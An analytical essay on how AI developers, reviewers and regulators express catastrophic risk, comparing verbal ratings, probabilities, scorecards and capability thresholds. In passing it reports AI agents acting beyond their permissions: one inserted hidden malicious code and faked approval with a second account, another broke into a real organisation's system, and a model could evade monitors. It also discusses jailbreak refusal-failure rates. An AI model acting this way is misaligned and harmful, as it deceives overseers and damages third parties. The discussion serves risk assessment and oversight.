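In April, Anthropic kept the label "very low" for Mythos Preview while acknowledging that the risk had gone up. A company could do this many times. A risk that starts at 1 in 100,000 can double nine times and still be only about 0.5%. If "very low" covers everything below 1%, the company could truthfully write "very low, but higher than for previous models" after each of the nine doublings.

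The added phrase is still better than the label alone, because readers learn from it that the risk has risen. Anthropic could also have estimated the size of the increase. An assessor who can't say whether a risk is 0.01% or 0.1% may have good evidence that it has roughly tripled, for instance because a new model is more capable and staff now let it do three times as much sensitive work unsupervised. Anthropic used a proportional figure in February, when it described the damage that sabotage might do.

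The report Anthropic published on 7 April also drew criticism for a sentence about having an "achievable path". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took this as a claim about keeping risk low as AI becomes far more powerful, and called the text incorrect or misleading. He estimated about a 10% chance that there was an achievable path to keeping the aggregate risk to around 2%. He added that risk reports in particular are supposed to avoid spin, and that leaving out future risk would be better than describing it inaccurately.

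Anthropic replied that it had meant only that it thought it had an achievable path to fixing the specific alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, not necessarily all future ones. By 10 April it had edited the sentence and logged the change, but it left the rating the same.

Greenblatt and Anthropic had been discussing two different events, and Anthropic may have been right about the one it meant. A number was useful here because assigning one to "an achievable path" requires first deciding which outcome the path leads to. If Anthropic's writers had tried to assign a probability before publishing the claim, they would probably have noticed the ambiguity.

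### Raising a label because of uncertainty

The most serious of the cybersecurity incidents behind the August change to "low" came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. According to ai.rud.is, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In one, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

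Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts of those tests. ai.rud.is called the higher rating a "precautionary bump" that the formal reasoning did not require.

But doubt about an argument is itself a reason to raise the probability. Suppose Anthropic's arguments, if sound, imply a risk of 0.01%, and that the risk is 5% if they contain a serious flaw. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the overall probability is

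0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%.

If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the overall probability becomes

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%,

more than eight times as high. The arguments are the same as before, and so is what they imply if they are sound. An assessor who moved from 0.06% to 0.51% would be reporting her best estimate, and caution would have nothing to do with it. thezvi agrees with raising the rating for this reason, and would do so even if every one of Anthropic's claims were persuasive.

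Anthropic called the change a precaution, which left readers unsure what "low" now meant. It could be the company's actual estimate after accounting for doubt about its own arguments, or a "very low" estimate with a safety margin added. Readers who add their own safety margin need to know which, or they may count the same doubt twice. Anthropic could also have helped readers by saying how far the rating might move once it had read the transcripts, which were already available.

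### Correcting a past rating

In August, Anthropic also decided that its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons should have been "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that this part of the report was more serious than the change to the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage.

The reason was a mistake in Anthropic's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors hired to rate the models' answers used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that employed them, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, its classifier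 flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62.

A verbal rating can turn out to be wrong even if no catastrophe happens. Anthropic's February rating relied on a false premise about which conversations the filters covered. The site ai.rud.is called the labels "the least interesting content" in the August report and thought the accounts of incidents were the useful part, because they contain specific claims that could be proven false. A rating with clearly stated premises has some of the same benefit.

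Readers can't tell from the correction how wrong the rating was, because a change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk was twice as high as Anthropic had thought or a hundred times as high. If Anthropic had written "below 0.01%" in February and "about 0.05%" in August, readers could have judged whether the company's methods needed minor or major changes.

In February, Anthropic did not know that the filters were missing, though the gap had by then lasted about nine months. Its rating can be defended as right for what the assessors knew, like the 4.3% chance of an asteroid hitting the Moon, only if it allowed for the chance of gaps they didn't know about. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main worry now is that it has made similar mistakes elsewhere. Its current ratings, for misalignment as well as weapons, should reflect that possibility.

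*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another old problem, which Anthropic found in August. In January, a month before Anthropic rated the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a security test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the incident is weak evidence of any wish to do harm. It does show that the assessors were missing relevant evidence when they rated the model.

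Outsiders can rarely find such gaps themselves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report.

### Should laboratories publish their own probabilities?

One proposal is that AI laboratories should publish their own probabilities for the catastrophes they rate. The August report contains both ratings and probabilities, and thezvi's responses to them give some indication of what this would change. On misalignment, thezvi was inclined to call the risk "medium" where Anthropic called it "low". Neither word is defined, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the probability, or by how much. On novel weapons, thezvi could identify two estimates that seemed "crazy low", the 5–20% chance that someone would use a finished weapon within a decade and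 the chance that a large nation would try to make one. Anyone can recalculate the risk with different figures. Raising the chance of use to 50%, for example, moves the top of the calculated range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20 per decade.

The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that there is little evidence. Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities for automated research are "difficult to assess", and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single figure would hide that disagreement, but so does a single word, as "serious possibility" did for Kent's board. Anthropic could ask the staff who work on the report for separate estimates and publish the range. If the estimates ran from 0.01% to 10%, readers would learn that the company didn't know the probability, which they can't tell from the word "low".

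Numbers can also seem more authoritative than they are. A journalist might report "1 in 20,000" and leave out the other end of the range, and a company has an obvious interest in choosing a small number that nobody can check against outcomes. This is a serious problem, but a company that writes "very low" has the same interest in sounding reassuring, and its critics have a less specific claim to challenge. Readers are right to distrust a number that isn't tied to a clear event, such as the score of 18 out of 100. That is a reason to define the event, as Anthropic did in its weapons estimate.

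Lawyers may prefer words because a company that publishes a 0.5% chance of mass deaths can expect the figure to be cited in a lawsuit. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors it was possible that its models could develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). "Possible" is consistent with almost any probability. Words may not be safer in court, though. If a company's staff privately estimated 2% and it published "very low", it would have to justify that wording. In any case, legal exposure explains why a company might prefer words, but it gives readers no reason to prefer them.

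In both February and August, Anthropic also concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test, a claim that needs more than a rating to support it. Suppose the benefits are worth $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Anthropic's work then passes only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the probability of catastrophe. To make this argument, the company needs an upper limit on that increase rather than a precise estimate, and it could publish the limit even if its staff disagree on the rest.

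## Outside reviews and scorecards of AI companies

A company that rates its own risks has an interest in the result, so outsiders have begun to check the ratings and grade the companies. They report their results as grades, percentages and multiples. Most of these measure something other than risk and can't be compared directly with a company's own rating, such as "very low".

### Grading the argument

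METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers 16 claims from the company's report. For each claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR answered the first two questions on a three-level scale.

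| Grade | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | No issues, or minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion |
| Non-critical | At least one significant issue, but none that significantly affects the key conclusion |
| Critical | At least one issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion |

METR gave 25 grades of "sufficient", six of "non-critical" and none of "critical". It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Those two were that the model Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely.

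The main claim, that Opus 4 contributed very little to catastrophic risk, received a "non-critical" rating on both scales, but METR still agreed with it. Readers can see this only because METR reported its agreement separately instead of giving a single overall grade.

The grades have a weakness that METR could not fix alone. Whether a flaw is critical depends on how strong the conclusion is, but the conclusion that risk is "very low" has no stated range. A flaw that means the risk could be 0.5% instead of 0.01% is critical if "very low" means below 0.1%, but harmless if it means below 1%.

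METR also used the words loosely. It agreed in its summary that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low" and in its conclusions that the risk was "very low", almost certainly meaning the same thing both times. But Anthropic later used the two as separate levels, so someone comparing labels across these documents could read METR's summary as a harsher verdict than Anthropic's own.

METR asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning any evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. This was one of METR's smaller criticisms, but it may be the most useful to other report writers.

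### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument had another gap, because AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

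METR wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

"Inadequate" was therefore a judgment of the argument, and a reader can't convert it into a probability of harm. Suppose she initially puts the chance that the model can automate research at 2%, and thinks a survey like Anthropic's would look reassuring 90% of the time if the model can't do it and 80% of the time if it can. A reassuring survey then lowers her estimate only to about 1.8%. If METR convinces her that the survey is worthless, her estimate goes back to 2%, and no higher. With a good test, on which a capable model would look incapable only 10% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time, a reassuring result would lower her estimate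 from 2% to about 0.2%.

METR made a similar allowance when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is some evidence of low risk, but it covers only incidents that somebody would have noticed. The January break-in by an early version of the same model, for example, went unnoticed until August.

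### A speed that METR could measure

One question METR could measure was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the research as significantly faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. "Less than two" was true of that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

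METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting estimates, which compare the recent rate of progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier one |
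|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

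These figures are much more informative than "significantly faster", but they depend on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. Squaring every score would keep the models in the same order but change the ratio to about 2.2, so "twice as fast" would be meaningless on a purely ordinal scale.

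The figures also changed meaning as people passed them on. METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reported this as "CI ~1.3x-3x". A confidence interval comes from a stated procedure with a stated error rate, but METR had offered only an informal judgement.

For catastrophic risk, METR gave a rating instead of a number. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were "low", though METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Knowing that research has doubled in speed helps an assessor estimate the risk of catastrophe, but the assessor still has to judge what the faster research leads to and whether safeguards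 keep up.

Outsiders could not check much of the work behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September against relying on evaluators' verdicts alone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra complains that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from ones that are friendly to the companies.

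It is reasonable to worry that outside reviewers will be too lenient with the companies they assess, since credit ratings were inflated when bond issuers paid for them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models. Anthropic also had the power to veto or redact the October 2026 review of its misalignment rating, as Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed, but it did neither.

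### SaferAI's percentages

Scorecards cover more companies in less depth. SaferAI, a non-profit that also builds quantitative models of AI misuse, scores companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve frameworks scores from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

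They judged each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a company never mentions scores 0%, one it "barely" acknowledges scores 10%, and the scale continues through 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of each one's importance and combined them into four dimensions, which count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, so its total is

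(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%.

OpenAI came second with 33%. If identifying and analysing risks counted twice as much as the other two dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 32% to 31%. Equal weights are a sensible default, but nothing about the frameworks makes them correct. The scores are also verbal judgements with numbers attached, so averaging them has the same problem as averaging "low" and "high".

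The "34%" is a relative index of how much of an ideal framework the company's document covers. A reader without this background might mistake it for a chance of safety or a share of the risk removed. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. A company can earn points for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the model card in which it had promised to share test results.

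SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest of its own. It contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Readers can check the reasons for that score because the researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each of their 780 judgements.

The study is most useful when read criterion by criterion. Stelling and colleagues say that a framework should state the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance, and none published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. These findings affect whether a reader can use a rating of "very low", but the total score doesn't show them.

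### Letter grades and assurance levels

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades conduct more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. They gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, using whatever weights they thought right. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

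| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, but both received a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. The steps between grades are also uneven, with 0.7 points between F and D- and 0.3 between D- and D. The conversion between letters and points follows the ordinary American school convention, which was not designed for comparing AI companies.

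Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety. The second grade is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it covers strategy, monitoring and research, not the chance of disaster. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use, so the lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI behaved worse.

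The two scorecards also rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, whereas other assessors also count things like safety research.

A third kind of scale grades the assessment instead of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In the terms used for climate findings, an assurance level describes confidence rather than likelihood, so an auditor at the highest level could report excellent evidence that a company was very dangerous.

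### Do the scores predict incidents?

Nobody appears to have shown that companies with better scores have fewer or milder incidents. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between typical and leading practice could make AI substantially safer "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they do not test this assumption.

It would be hard to test whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents. With nine companies, a rank correlation between scores and incidents would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Companies with more users will have more incidents whatever their policies. More open companies also disclose more of their incidents, and the *AI Safety Index* rewards disclosure, so companies with high scores could have more recorded incidents even if they had fewer actual ones. Because the index now counts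 major incidents, a fair test would have to leave that indicator out.

Assessors also miss whatever companies have not yet disclosed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the missing bioweapon filters that Anthropic disclosed in August.

The assessors have reasons to publish scores even if the scores aren't predictions. The Future of Life Institute wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation. They also argue that a company can't easily claim that better commitments are impossible, because a framework that matched the best existing company on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That argument is sound, and it requires only that the criteria describe things worth doing.

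Reputational pressure is less dependable, because a company can improve its score by improving its document. Stelling and colleagues concede that public scoring may encourage commitments made mainly for show. Companies may also abandon their commitments. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for a policy from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, retreating from its commitments to pause.

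## Capability levels in company policies and law

The companies' pledges to pause had depended on what their models could do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy defined capability levels and the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable at each. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers a dozen companies, finds that most of their policies describe capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. These ordinal levels rank models by capability, not by how likely the models are to cause harm.

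### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

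| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
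| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer in 2024 | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. It dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. If a scale is used only to trigger responses, it doesn't need separate levels that lead to the same response.

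OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means only that someone can identify a way for the harm to happen, so none of these criteria requires an estimate of how probable the harm is.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "Tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harms. It also sets alert thresholds, which should warn staff if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

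Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels. If the model reaches one, Google judges whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, considering how well they work, how widely Google will release the model and what rival models already offer. The framework gives no probability for an acceptable risk, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

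### Acting without a probability

A capability trigger can work without a probability estimate if the harm requires that capability. A model that cannot help design a pathogen adds nothing to the risk of someone making one, however many people want to. Testing a model for the capability is also much easier than estimating how many people will try to make a pathogen.

OpenAI used its scale this way in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It gave no probability. It restricted Astra's network access, monitored all its work as an agent and paused any activity that did not yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring increased the computing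 needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

Suppose such precautions cost $200 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model were Critical. They are worth taking if the probability that it is Critical exceeds 2%. Someone who has tested the model and still can't rule this out probably puts the chance above 2%, and doesn't need to decide whether it is 20% or 80%. But whoever sets the trigger has to judge that a false alarm costs much less than failing to catch a Critical model.

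Readers learn less from a capability level if the company has not committed to a response. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's old policy required it to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Since February 2026, the company has allowed itself to respond more flexibly. That may lead to better decisions, but outsiders can no longer predict the response from the level, so they have a greater need for an estimate of the risk itself.

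### When "Critical" does not mean critical risk

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. Both conclusions can be true, because the Critical level describes what the model could do, while the conclusion about risk takes safeguards into account. A reader who takes "Critical" to mean "critical risk" is mistaking a capability level for a risk rating.

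A model at a lower capability level can even pose more risk than one at a higher level. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High for cybersecurity. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and Astra failed to refuse 8.5%. If real attackers succeeded at the same rates, Astra would be the greater risk only if the expected harm from each successful request were more than about 4.8 times as high as with Sol.

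Astra might well do that much more harm, since it can carry out attacks that Sol cannot. The test requests were also not a random sample of what attackers will try, and both models have other safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra was better at respecting security limits but could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The ratings "High" and "Critical" are not enough to tell which model is more likely to cause a disaster.

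OpenAI's staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but the framework does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize". The board member deciding on a $10 million safeguard would have the same difficulty with this phrase as with "very low".

### A threshold met on a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds includes a number. It is met if AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

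A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Acting on a forecast is sensible if safeguards take months to build. But a forecast needs a date and a probability, and Anthropic's determination didn't include either. Investors can't tell whether Anthropic thought a doubling was 55% or 95% likely, or whether it expected one within weeks or within a year. Anthropic could have defined the trigger as, say, a 20% chance of a doubling within six months. Readers would then have known that "We have met the threshold" meant the company put the chance at 20% or more.

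### Setting capability levels from an acceptable risk

A company could also choose its capability levels by first deciding how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a limit on acceptable risk a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators in other industries set such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

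Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 100 groups a year will try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, for a total of about 0.1%. If every group used the model, the company would reach its limit when the model raised each group's chance to 1 in 50,000, for a total of about 0.2%. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at the ability to double an attacker's chance of success.

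If safeguards deny help to 90 of the 100 groups, the other ten may together add the whole 0.1 points, so each one's chance can rise by 1 in 10,000, to eleven times what it was. This calculation gives the company a reason for its capability threshold and for the strength of the safeguards it requires beyond that threshold. Critics who think the estimate of 100 groups is wrong can say so and recalculate.

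Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Using the same limit for different dangers would also help the company divide its safety budget sensibly. Without a shared limit, it might put the thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation at very different levels of risk. They concede that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Someone must also decide how much risk the benefits of AI justify, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. They would therefore use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, at least until estimates improve.

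Researchers found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) found that companies still mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, often without a safety margin for errors in testing. The companies have adopted the last of Koessler and colleagues' three steps without the first two. OpenAI's framework links High biological capability to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but doesn't give the starting likelihood or the size of the increase.

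*Open Problems* also warns against measuring added risk from a baseline that keeps moving, such as rivals' latest models. Each release can then seem to add little while the total risk climbs. OpenAI avoids this in its High level for biology by comparing models with the tools available in 2021. However, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's.

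### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels (SILs) are an ordinal scale that engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system, such as an emergency valve, has to be. For systems that rarely have to act, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels, each corresponding to a range of failure probabilities.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
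| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) after assessing the risk. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without a valve, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The valve may fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. Someone who knows only that the valve meets SIL 3 can look up the range of failure probabilities for that level and use it in calculations.

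Feakins and colleagues see a potential parallel between safety integrity levels (SILs) and both Google's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and suggest developing equivalent industry standards for AI. The parallel with Google's levels is loose, since a SIL measures how well a safeguard works and a capability level measures what the model can do. A closer equivalent would be a standard for safeguards, such as a requirement that a filter miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Astra's refusals failed in 8.5% of OpenAI's tests, which would put them in SIL 1, although refusals are only one of Astra's safeguards.

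Such bands may not suit AI. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about SILs even in conventional engineering, and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as advanced AI. A worn valve fails more or less at random, so engineers can learn its failure rate from enough tests. But an attacker who finds wording that defeats a filter can reuse and share it, so a filter that misses one test prompt in 1,000 could fail almost every time against people who know that prompt.

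Even without attackers, a company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. The test requests would have to be like those the filter will receive in use. To decide whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough, the company would also need to know how often people will make dangerous requests.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires that measures against the gravest risks of general-purpose models take both severity and probability into account. The EU first identifies the models of concern by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful for deciding which models to examine but not for deciding whether to release them.

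The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies guidance on estimating those risks but doesn't require a probability. According to *Open Problems*, a company may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The estimates may be in words, numbers or both.

| Format | Example | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" | Nothing without a definition |
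| Matrix in words | "Probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" | Nothing without definitions |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | A range of expected harm |

If a company reported a 0.1–1% chance of €1–10 billion in damage, the expected harm would be between €1 million and €100 million. The company could also write "moderate" and still be using a permitted format. But if it converted the words in a risk matrix to ranks and multiplied them, it could put its risks in the wrong order. Some organisations already do this with their own risk matrices.

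The code also asks companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover weaknesses in testing, safeguards that people may bypass, and improvements to the model after assessment. A regulator can check this margin when the estimate is 0.2% and the limit is 1%, but can hardly do so when the estimate is "moderate" and the limit is "high".

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as the administration of justice. Providers can exempt a system from the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found that the EU had not presented a specific method for calculating that risk. A provider can therefore report the small chance of harm per interaction instead of the much larger chance of at least one harm in a year.

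Providers can also exploit a lack of data. Gasiola and colleagues point out that someone who equates probability with observed frequency will report zero for any harm that has not yet appeared in the records, which gives them a reason to keep few records. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 interactions and finds no harm. The observed frequency is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million interactions a year would produce about 3,000 harms. A cautious regulator would therefore use 0.3%, even if a provider hoping to avoid regulation preferred zero.

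California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does not require a probability either. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition quantifies the severity of the harm but does not give a number for "material". Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and they can comply by using levels like "High" and "Critical".

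## Probabilities built from parts: reactor accidents and AI misuse

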